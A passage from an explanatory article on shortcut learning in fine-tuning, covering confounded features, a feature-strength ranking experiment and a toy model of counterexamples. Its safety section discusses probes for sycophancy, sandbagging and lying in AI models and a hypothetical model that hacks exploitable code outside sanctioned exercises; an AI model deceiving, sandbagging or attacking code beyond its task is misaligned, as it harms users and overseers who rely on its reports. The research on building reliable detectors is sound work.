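# Using counterexamples to separate an intended concept from a correlated shortcut in fine-tuning data

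## Why can a model fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong concept?

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a large, general body of data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job, such as sorting documents or answering in a certain style. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. The intended concept is the property that the dataset's builder wants the labels to mark. But training supplies only inputs and labels, and some other property of the inputs may match the labels just as well. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the builder meant.

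Suppose a team wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose. It gathers passages of each, and through some accident of sourcing all the code is in Spanish (its comments, variable names and printed messages) while all the prose is in English. Two yes-or-no properties make four kinds of passage:

| | In Spanish | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Agreeing cell: in the training data, label "code" | Conflict cell (concept-only): missing |
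| Prose | Conflict cell (shortcut-only): missing | Agreeing cell: in the training data, label "prose" |

The concept and the shortcut are both present or both absent in the agreeing cells, while only one of them is present in the conflict cells. Their correlation in the training data is a confound, and it is perfect here because every training example falls in an agreeing cell. If the data had included a few English programs, the confound would be partial.

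When a language model is fine-tuned only on English prose and Spanish code, language and text type both predict the label. The model learns to sort by language, so it groups English code with the prose and Spanish prose with the code.

### Two rules with the same loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. For a single example, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Two rules the classifier might learn are a code rule and a language rule. The code rule gives the label "code" a probability of 0.99 if the passage contains code and 0.01 otherwise. The language rule gives "code" a probability of 0.99 if the passage is in Spanish and 0.01 if it is in English.

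The code rule and the language rule both assign the correct label a probability of 0.99 on Spanish code and English prose, for a loss of about 0.01 per passage. The training set contains nothing else, so the two rules have the same total loss however many such passages the team collects. Their predictions differ only on the combinations missing from the training set. For an English program, the code rule still has a loss of about 0.01, while the language rule has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

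Researchers often report a classifier's output as log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the probability of one chosen label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats is even odds, and each added nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats, and a probability of 0.01 is −4.6 nats. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look similar, but the second is 9.2 nats, twice the first. Log-odds also directly show feature preference, meaning which of two features a trained model follows on the conflict cells. For example, a classifier that gives the label "code" +4.6 nats on Spanish prose and −4.6 nats on English code is following language.

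When two rules give the same training loss, which one a model learns depends on its architecture, its earlier training, the optimisation procedure and the random seed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners, so the network could use either shape or location. It could also count white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned location. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures would have had to learn a different rule, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image and so cannot use location by design.

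D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. In pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out performance stayed the same, but the models behaved differently on tests designed to expose what they relied on. D'Amour and colleagues describe the outcome as an arbitrary choice among equally good predictors. That may be too strong for features as distinct as language and code, where one number per feature is enough to predict which one the model learns.

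A counterexample is a training example from a conflict cell with the label the intended concept requires, such as an English program labelled "code" or a Spanish letter labelled "prose". It breaks the tie between the two rules because, on either example, the language rule has a loss of 4.6 and the code rule has a loss of 0.01. Whether training then produces the code rule has to be tested, since a model could instead learn the language rule and memorise the exceptions.

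Real datasets usually contain some examples in which the shortcut and the intended concept conflict, yet models rely on the shortcut anyway. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied review datasets in which the label records whether the writer was pleased. In the Yelp data, reviews that mention food are mostly positive. A model can learn "food means positive" and apply it to a complaint about an overdressed Thai steak, even if those words never occurred in training. When the researchers strengthened such correlations by removing reviews that went against a topic's majority label, average accuracy on texts about the topic fell from 79.4% to 74.3%. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which networks preferred the less predictive of two features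 because it was easier to extract from the input.

### Why held-out accuracy stays high

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut. If a collection contains only Spanish code and English prose, so does a random tenth of it, and the language rule scores 100% on that tenth. In the star-and-moon experiment, the network did very well on new pictures with the old layout but fell to random guessing once location no longer indicated the answer.

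With a partial confound, the error shows up in held-out data but barely lowers average accuracy. If 2% of passages come from the conflict cells, a classifier that relies only on language is right 98% of the time but wrong on every conflict passage. Anyone who looks only at the average will mistake it for a good classifier with a little noise.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Testing it on more scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut still worked there. *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, which describes a diagnostic tool for fine-tuned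 models, makes the same point about validation data, the held-out portion that developers use to choose between versions of a model. If the shortcut is in both the training and validation data, the metrics can look excellent until the model is deployed.

Testing on data from a different source helps, but an average score can still hide a shortcut. On common benchmarks of shifted data, models that score higher on their original source also tend to score higher on the new one, which suggests that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out of Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern often comes from pooling unlike examples. The pooled test sets contain coherent subsets, sometimes more than half the test set, where higher accuracy on the original source predicts lower accuracy on the shifted data, so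 choosing the model with the best held-out score means choosing a worse one for those examples.

Measuring accuracy separately on each cell of the grid does reveal the error. D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation and class it as one of their stress tests. It requires someone to know which second property to split by and to have examples in which that property doesn't match the first.

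### Who decides what counts as a shortcut

Suppose a second team takes the same passages of Spanish code and English prose, renames the labels "Spanish" and "English", and trains a language identifier. Now language is the intended concept and the presence of code is the shortcut, and the model that failed at the first team's task works well for the second team.

Whether a correlation counts as a "shortcut" depends on what the model was intended to learn. Bell and Wang (2024) reached this conclusion in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* after surveying 200 papers and analysing 65 of them in depth. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. They object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a person would use, or does harm. A correlation can be spurious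 by one of these standards and acceptable by another. For example, the brightness of the night sky has no causal effect on the tides (the phase of the moon governs both), but someone who only wanted to predict tides could still use it. Geirhos and colleagues, who also place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder", point out that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human judgement instead of copying the cues people use.

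Anyone can measure the correlation by counting how many Spanish passages contain code. But the count doesn't determine whether code or Spanish is the intended concept, so a person or an explicit specification has to determine the correct label for counterexamples, where one feature appears without the other. Hermann and colleagues note that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidental correlations in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily.

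### A short history

The problem is older than neural networks. Psychologists call it unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The same effect is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the people around him. Machine learning researchers have discussed it under several headings, including dataset bias and the "tank legend", a much-repeated tale of a network that learned the lighting of its photographs instead of the tanks in them. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these under the term shortcut learning in 2020. A year earlier, in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) had named the idea of giving a model a small amount of disambiguating data. They exposed trained language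 models to a few examples, in some cases as few as 100, from the test sets on which the models did badly. They wanted to diagnose the failure, reasoning that the original data had probably lacked variety if a few examples fixed it, and that the weakness probably lay in the model if they did not.

### Where the confusion matters for safety

Developers increasingly want classifiers that flag bad behaviour by AI systems. These can be fine-tuned models or probes, which are small classifiers trained on another model's internal activations while that model stays fixed. The probes in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, are logistic regressions on the activations of single layers and of smaller components within them. High accuracy means that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but that information may be a confounded cue rather than the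 intended concept.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the agreeing form of sycophancy as echoing a user's claim even when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the assistant agrees. A team training a detector for this behaviour might find that the user is visibly seeking validation in every sycophantic example, because earlier training rewarded agreement in that situation. The detector may then learn to recognise users who want validation instead of sycophancy. If so, it will raise false alarms when the assistant honestly corrects such a user, and it will miss the rarer cases where the assistant gives in to a user who is brisk and neutral.

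*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) checks for this kind of confound by testing whether the internal features it uses merely track things like verbosity or a polite tone. It finds that they correlate with seven attributes of sycophancy better than random features do. But politeness is one of the seven, so this result doesn't rule out that the features track a polite tone. Polite replies that still correct the user would be a better test.

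Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, raises a different difficulty because natural examples may not exist. A team might then generate all its positives with one elaborate pipeline of prompts, and the detector could learn to recognize the pipeline's output instead of sandbagging. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies that open-weight models produced under pressure in 12 settings, fine-tuned detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truth, where 0.5 is guessing. It rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. They think a sycophancy detector had learned patterns of agreement and a sandbagging detector had learned denials of ability.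 They also offer other explanations, including that some of the supposed lies were not lies, and about a quarter of their labels changed on review.

Artificial positive examples can apparently teach the intended concept. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports that probes trained only on instructed dishonesty or simple role-play scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at detecting realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. This deception included deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. But a model can score well on data from the same pipeline that produced its training examples whether it learned the intended concept or a shortcut.

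The same confusion can affect a model's actions as well as a detector's flags. A developer might train a model to hack when the prompt tells it to, using data in which that instruction appears only in security exercises. The intended rule is to hack on instruction, but hacking whenever the task looks like a security exercise fits the data equally well. A model that learned the second rule could attack any exploitable-looking code it came across in ordinary work. Two kinds of counterexamples separate the two rules. The first kind is easy to write, and consists of exercises without the instruction, in which the model does the plain task and leaves the flaw alone. The second kind contains instructions to hack outside any exercise, and the developer has to decide what the model should do in those cases before writing them.

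## Which of two perfectly correlated features does a model learn?

Before writing counterexamples, a developer who suspects a confound would like to know what the model will learn without them. It may learn the intended concept anyway, leaving little to fix. If it would learn the shortcut, the developer also needs to know how strongly it would favor the shortcut. Training loss can't distinguish the two rules because both fit the data equally well, so the prediction has to be based on how easily the model can extract each feature.

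### Predictivity and availability

In earlier work on vision, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images containing two features that predicted the label equally well. According to a summary by Hermann and colleagues, the networks tended to represent one feature at the expense of the other. The feature they represented was typically the one that a linear classifier could decode better from the untrained network. In some cases, the networks relied more on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label than on a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation.

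Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is whatever else makes a model use it more than the statistics would justify. To vary the two separately, they generated each training example from two hidden numbers, one for the intended concept and one for the shortcut. The sign of the concept number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. They multiplied each number by a scale factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. Increasing a number's scale factor makes its feature a larger part of the input without adding information about the label.

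They then trained networks on 3,200 such examples and tested them on a grid of 900 points that covered all combinations of the two numbers. Using the second feature can improve accuracy when neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so they counted reliance on it as bias only when it exceeded that of a statistically optimal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With the shortcut scaled to 64 times the concept, they relied on it too much even when its predictivity was only 85%. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The same bias appeared with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the feature carried by the larger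 shape, even when that feature was less predictive.

Two perfectly correlated features predict the label equally well, so which one a model learns depends on their availability, or how easily the model can use each one. Pretraining makes some properties of text much easier for a language model to use than others. Researchers usually measure this by extractability, which is how easily a classifier can decode a feature from the model's representations.

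Surface features such as length or punctuation are not always the most available. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Each prompt held 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well, and all the test texts were ones on which the rules disagreed. Two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generally followed a review's sentiment rather than its length, its final punctuation mark or whether it contained the word "food".

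The two versions differed on tasks that involve a pair of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The original model tended to use shallow cues like word overlap, while the version further trained to follow instructions used the relation the dataset's builders intended. Across all the tasks except sentiment, the original model gave the standard label on 39.5% of conflict examples and the instruction-trained model on 59.1%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed the second model to similar tasks. Whatever the reason, how available a feature is depends on the model's training history as well as on the text.

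### One number per feature

Si and colleagues compared each dataset's standard label with a few alternatives. In 2026 a researcher working largely through AI agents came closer to testing every possible pair among 37 text features, to find out whether a single ranking could predict which feature a model would learn from each pair.

Each feature is a yes-or-no property of a passage. Some concern style, such as whether the passage is in Spanish or English, confident or hedged, emotional or detached. Others concern structure, such as whether it tells a story or argues for a thesis. Content and behaviour features include false claims, harmful advice, sycophantic replies and a writer's references to being an AI. Mechanical features include the planted word "walnut", a random string of characters, text in capitals, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits that resemble them.

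The 37 features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of them it was possible to write passages for all four cells of the grid. The researcher trained on each of these pairs in both directions, for 1,326 contests. The training data might be Spanish code and English prose in one direction, and English code and Spanish prose in the other.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a short program added the mechanical marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read every passage and labelled its two features separately, to check that the passage belonged in its cell. Both classes drew on the same pool of subjects, so that the subject would not become a third cue. For example, one subject shared by medical and ordinary text was clearing a blockage, in an artery for the medical version and in a drain for the ordinary one.

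The researcher fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to classify passages as X or Y. Each prompt contained a passage and asked which category it belonged to, without saying what the letters meant. For comparison, the researcher trained two probes on the original model's activations. One used the average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passage, and the other used only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

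The score for a contest is the average log-odds, over the two conflict cells, in favour of one feature. Suppose a classifier has learned X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. If it favours X by 6 nats on Spanish prose and Y by 4 nats on English code, both answers follow language, and the score is 5 nats for language over code. If it instead favoured X by 4 nats on English code, that answer would follow code, and the score would drop to (6 − 4)/2, or 1 nat.

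Feature strength turns these scores into a ranking. Each feature *A* gets one number, *s*(*A*), chosen so that for every pair

score for *A* over *B* ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

The method resembles Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. A least-squares fit finds the strengths whose differences best match the measured scores. If language had a strength of 8, emotional tone 3 and lying −4 (numbers invented for illustration), the model should follow language over tone by 5 nats, tone over lying by 7 and language over lying by 12. Adding the same constant to every strength changes none of these predictions, so only the differences are meaningful.

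Such numbers need not exist. If the model followed language over tone, tone over lying, and lying over language, no set of strengths would fit. To test the idea that features have such strengths, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe on averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out pairs where the strengths predict the right winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
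| Sets of three features with a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

If coin flips decided which feature in each pair a model learned, three features would have a consistent order 75% of the time, so the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, though circular orders are still very rare. The prediction of left-out pairs is stronger evidence. It means a developer could test a feature against some others and predict, with reasonable confidence, which feature a model would learn in a pairing that hadn't been tested.

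Simpler explanations are poor predictors of which feature the model learns. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, passage length scores 0.53, and subject and paragraph layout score 0.50. A predictor that uses only which words occur scores about 0.67, but features such as Spanish and code come with their own vocabulary.

The other models in the table were two larger Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, so the probe ranking is almost the same in models from three different developers. The fine-tuning ranking varies more. Its lowest correlation, 0.82, is with Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four. This may be a sign that the ranking shifts as models grow, but the comparison used only 100 pairs and the uncertainty is wide.

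In smaller checks, the researcher changed the format of the task. When the passage and question were presented as a chat, the model preferred the same feature in 91 of 100 pairs, and in most of the exceptions the two features were nearly tied. Other label words and free-form answers also made little difference. When the model was given examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, its preferences had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with those from fine-tuning, though they were about a sixth as large and a model this small can barely learn from its prompt.

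The ranking also held when models learned behaviours instead of labels. The researcher trained models to act differently on the two classes, for instance cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, and then checked which feature triggered the behaviour on conflict passages. When the two features clearly differed in strength, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier had, and training on preferences gave the same result. These checks used an earlier list of 21 features, which lacked many of the safety-related properties and mechanical marks.

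### Which features are strong

Leetspeak and language are among the strongest features. Both alter nearly every word of a passage, so evidence for them appears throughout the text. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and AI self-reference are among the weakest.

If the behaviour a detector is meant to find is perfectly correlated with style or format in its training data, the detector will probably learn the style or format instead. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on emotional passages that contained lies and detached passages that did not. It then classified a detached account of the tides, in which every sentence was false, with the detached, truthful passages by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. It also classified a truthful but gushing passage about the human skeleton with the emotional, lying passages by 10.4 nats.

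A model with 1.7 billion parameters might fail to detect many falsehoods, in which case a larger model should do better. The researcher repeated the safety contests on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. With fine-tuning, all the safety features were stronger than in the smaller model. Harmfulness gained a lot and became more competitive with the other features, while lying, sycophancy and the rest gained less and mostly stayed weak. The gains were smaller with probes. Limited knowledge may therefore explain part of the weakness, but a larger model can still learn tone instead of truth when both fit the labels.

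A feature's strength also depends on which layer the probe's activations come from. Language is strong in the early layers, drops sharply in the middle, and is strongest near the end. Whether a passage argues for a thesis is weak in the early and late layers but among the strongest features in the middle, which fits the common view that middle layers represent more abstract properties of a text. Moving a safety probe to another layer is unlikely to help with lying, sycophancy or AI self-reference, which are among the weakest features at every layer. Harmfulness and refusal vary more across layers.

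### Why a probe's preference is predictable

For the probe, a short calculation explains why one number per feature is enough. Take the average activation of all passages with feature *A* and subtract the average of all passages without it. The result is a vector **a**, the activation difference for *A*, and **b** is the same thing for *B*. Let **m** be the average over all four cells, and suppose that the two features simply add. Then the four cells have these averages:

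- both features: **m** + (**a** + **b**)/2
- neither feature: **m** − (**a** + **b**)/2
- only *A*: **m** + (**a** − **b**)/2
- only *B*: **m** − (**a** − **b**)/2

Training on the first two cells gives a probe that points along the line between them, in the direction **a** + **b**, with its boundary at **m**. To see how it classifies a passage with only *A*, project that passage's offset from **m** onto the probe's direction:

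(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

The terms that involve both **a** and **b** cancel. If **a** is longer than **b**, the margin is positive and the probe assigns the passage to the class that had both features, so it has followed *A*. If **b** is longer, it has followed *B*. With lengths of 3 and 2, the margin is (9 − 4)/2, or 2.5 in favour of *A*. The margin is a difference between two numbers that each depend on one feature. This matches the assumed form of feature strength, with strength proportional to the squared length of the activation difference.

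The result is exact for a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearest class average, and approximate for the strongly regularised logistic regression in these experiments. Real activations also don't add exactly as the result assumes. Even so, measured activation differences describe the probe strengths well, including those for unusual features such as leetspeak and the random string.

This result differs from the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models, which include probes, have little bias towards the larger feature. That is probably because their two features sometimes disagreed in training, so the data contained information about how well each one predicted the label. When two features are perfectly correlated, the data contains no such information, and their relative size determines which one the model favours.

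Fine-tuning is harder to explain because it changes the activations. Across the 37 features, the strengths from fine-tuning and from the averaged probe have a rank correlation of only 0.63. The mechanical marks cause much of the disagreement. A single planted string hardly changes an average over a whole passage, yet a fine-tuned model may follow it readily. Perhaps fine-tuning teaches the model to attend to the one place where the string occurs, though the researcher couldn't establish this. Activation differences at the last token of the prompt track the fine-tuning strengths better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, because the activations there already contain whatever information from the passage the model will use for its answer.

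A probe's preference is therefore a poor predictor of which feature a fine-tuned classifier will learn, especially when the suspected shortcut is a small fixed mark such as a signature or a stock opening sentence. A probe on the last token predicts this better and still requires no fine-tuning.

### Where a single ranking fails

In fine-tuning, the direction of the correlation sometimes changes which feature a model learns, so strength alone can't explain the result. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the researcher reversed the pairing, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, the model learned confidence. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with parenthetical asides, and when argumentative structure was paired with a planted string.

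In most of these pairs, the activation differences **a** and **b** overlap, meaning that they point in partly similar or opposite directions. But some pairs with a large overlap don't show the effect, and the researcher found no rule that predicts which ones will. Probes are almost unaffected, as the calculation above implies, because reversing the correlation swaps the roles of **a** + **b** and **a** − **b** and leaves their product the same.

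Fine-tuning results are also unstable when two features have similar strengths. About 40% of these runs produced a model that gave the same letter to nearly every passage and used neither feature. In other cases, retraining on the same data produced a model that used a different feature. D'Amour and colleagues described a similar arbitrary choice among equally good predictors, but here it occurred mostly when the features were nearly equal in strength.

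The scoring method hides this collapse. If a model favors answer X by 8 nats regardless of the passage, it appears to follow language by 8 nats in one conflict cell and code by 8 nats in the other, so its average score is zero. A score near zero can come from a model that weighs the features evenly or from one that has learned nothing. Ordinary held-out accuracy distinguishes the two, because a constant answer is right only half the time on balanced data, so a collapse is much easier to detect than a shortcut.

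A feature's strength also depends somewhat on how it appears in the text. For 33 of the features, the researcher could write a more intense version to use when that feature had been losing, such as the account of the tides in which every sentence was a lie. In fine-tuning, this moved the score towards the losing feature by about 3.7 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by 40. The shift was 6.7 nats in close contests and changed the winner in 58% of them. Where the features were already far apart, it was only 2.2 nats, too little to overturn preferences of 10 to 30 nats. With the probe, the average shift was 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

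So making the intended concept more blatant is a weak substitute for breaking the correlation. It may lead a fine-tuned classifier to learn the concept instead of the shortcut when the shortcut is only slightly stronger. But when the shortcut is something like leetspeak and the concept is lying, even absurd lies are unlikely to be enough.

Real datasets can also contain more than two features that correlate with the labels. In a test with six correlated features, where each class had its own feature, the agreement between probes and fine-tuning weakened by an amount that depended on which layer the probe's activations came from. A ranking based on pairs may not be much help in predicting which of six features a model will rely on, or whether it will combine several.

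### How far to trust the ranking

AI agents ran most of the experiments from human ideas, and the agents often misread their instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, though an automated reviewer examined the work and spot checks reproduced the main figures. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

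The biggest worry is that Haiku may have left unintended traces in the passages it generated, which could act as an extra feature. The researcher read only a sample of them. Length is one candidate, because the researcher matched it only in the test passages. But length barely predicts which feature wins, and a hidden cue would have to behave consistently across hundreds of pairs to produce such an orderly ranking.

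The low rank of the safety features is more vulnerable to this problem. Sonnet's check confirmed that a passage contained a false claim or a sycophantic reply, but not that this was as noticeable as the passage being in Spanish. One false sentence in an otherwise accurate paragraph is a faint signal. The more intense passages partly address this concern, since extravagant lies still lost most of their clear-cut contests. But those passages came from the same kind of pipeline, and a model could find lies or flattery from real deployments easier or harder to detect. A team that wants to know how its own concept ranks would do better to measure it on its own data, which takes only a modest set of passages from the two conflict cells.

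## How do counterexamples change what the model learns?

Counterexamples stop a model from fitting the labels with the shortcut alone, but it can still follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. For instance, if an English program contains an odd variable name, a model can learn to label text containing that name as code and still treat all other English text as prose. A model small enough to solve by hand shows when training should favour memorising the exceptions over learning the intended concept.

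### A toy model

The toy model is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Each input has three parts:

- a concept coordinate, which is +*t* for code and −*t* for prose
- a shortcut coordinate, which is +*a* for Spanish and −*a* for English
- a private direction of length *r*, at right angles to everything else, which stands for whatever is unique to that example

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. It answers "code" if the total is positive and "prose" if it is negative. An example's margin is this total, with the sign flipped if the correct label is "prose", so a positive margin means the answer is correct. We assume training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the usual loss approaches this solution, up to an overall scale, if it runs for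 long enough without regularisation.

Let *a* = 2, *t* = 0.5 and *r* = 4, so the shortcut is four times the size of the concept. A classifier that uses only the concept needs a weight of 2 on it, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. The squared weight is 4, and the classifier has nothing to memorise.

A classifier that uses only the shortcut needs a weight of 0.5, whose square is 0.25. On a counterexample, the shortcut contributes −1, so the private direction has to contribute +2 to bring the margin up to 1. That takes a private weight of 2/4 = 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squares. With *n* counterexamples, the total is 0.25 + 0.25*n*. Memorising a single exception therefore gives a much smaller sum of squares than using the concept (0.5 against 4), and the two are equal at *n* = 15.

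The best solution is a mixture of the two. Let α be the shortcut's share of the margin on an agreeing example, with the concept supplying the other 1 − α. This assumes that there are so many agreeing examples that memorising even a small part of each one would cost too much. The shortcut's weight is then α/*a* and the concept's weight is (1 − α)/*t*. On a counterexample, the concept contributes 1 − α and the shortcut contributes −α, for a total of 1 − 2α. The private direction has to supply the missing 2α, which takes a weight of 2α/*r*. The sum of squares is

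α²/*a*² + (1 − α)²/*t*² + 4*n*α²/*r*².

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α/*a*² − (1 − α)/*t*² + 4*n*α/*r*² = 0,

and therefore

α = (1/*t*²) / (1/*a*² + 1/*t*² + 4*n*/*r*²).

A new counterexample has a private direction that the classifier has never seen and gives no weight, so its score is just 1 − 2α. If this is negative, the classifier follows the shortcut. It switches to the concept when α falls below one half, which happens when

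*n* > (*r*²/4)(1/*t*² − 1/*a*²).

| Counterexamples in training (*n*) | Shortcut's share of the margin (α) | Margin memorised per counterexample (2α) | Score on a new counterexample (1 − 2α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | – | −0.88 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.78 | −0.78 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.42 | +0.58 |
| 240 | 0.06 | 0.12 | +0.88 |

With no counterexamples, the classifier follows whichever feature is larger. This agrees with the earlier calculation for probes, where the longer activation difference won.

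### What the toy model predicts

With five counterexamples in the training set, the classifier gets every training example right, including those five, but still misclassifies new counterexamples. To find out whether the counterexamples have worked, a developer therefore has to test on others that were not in the training set. The five do help, moving the score from −0.88 to −0.45, but a test that only counts right and wrong answers would show no progress until the training set had fifteen counterexamples.

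The threshold depends on how easily the model can memorise and on how large the concept is. If examples have no private detail (*r* = 0), memorisation is impossible and one counterexample is enough. If the concept were twice as large (*t* = 1), the threshold would drop from 15 to 3.

The number of agreeing examples doesn't appear in the formula, because adding more of them changes nothing once the shared weights give them their full margin. This is exact only in the limit, but it is a good approximation. In the same problem, increasing the number of agreeing examples from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 12.8 to 14.7. In experiments on 37 text features, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* likewise found that the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their fraction.

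Exact copies of a counterexample add nothing. A copy has the same private direction as the original, so the weight that memorises one also memorises the other. For the same reason, giving a counterexample extra weight in the loss does not change the final solution. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton similarly found that when they trained real networks without regularisation, the effect of weighting some examples more heavily faded during training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), penalising large model weights partly restored the effect.

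Counterexamples that share an irrelevant mark are nearly as bad as copies. If they are all English programs from one repository with the same licence header, the classifier can learn "this header means code" and classify them all correctly with a single weight. If the header contributes a component of length *q* to each private direction, the term 4*n*/*r*² in the formula for α cannot exceed 4/*q*², however many counterexamples the developer adds. With the sizes used here, a header of length 1.1 is enough to keep the classifier relying on the shortcut, though it makes up only about 8% of the squared length of the private detail.

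Neural networks can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. For some patterns, the network needed only one to three such images, in datasets of 50,000 or more, before adding the pattern to test images raised its predicted probability of that class on many of them. Networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small ones.

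### Why proportion can still matter

The toy model describes where training ends up if it runs for long enough. At the start, the proportion of counterexamples is what counts. If all weights begin at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the average loss changes the concept weight in proportion to *t*, since the concept always matches the label. It changes the shortcut weight in proportion to *a*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the counterexample rate, because each counterexample cancels the contribution of one agreeing example. After this step, a new counterexample gets the right label only if

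*t*² > *a*²(1 − 2*p*).

With *a* = 2 and *t* = 0.5, the rate would have to exceed 46.9%, which means almost as many counterexamples as agreeing examples. As training continues, the agreeing examples reach a low loss and have less and less influence on the model's weights. The counterexamples still have a high loss, so they account for more of each update, and the solution gradually moves towards the one in the table. Copying the counterexamples or giving them extra loss weight does help a run that stops early, because it raises the effective rate. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) similarly finds that, with weak regularisation, example weights affect how fast training reaches the final margin but not the margin itself.

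Ordinary training may stop well before the limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) trained the final layer of image and text classifiers and compared its weights with the largest-margin solution, which is the toy model's solution up to scale. The weights still hadn't converged to it after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group of examples also poorly predicted test accuracy on that group. A real fine-tuning run probably falls somewhere between the first step and the limit, so the threshold of 15 should not be used as a forecast for one.

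### Memorised exceptions in larger models

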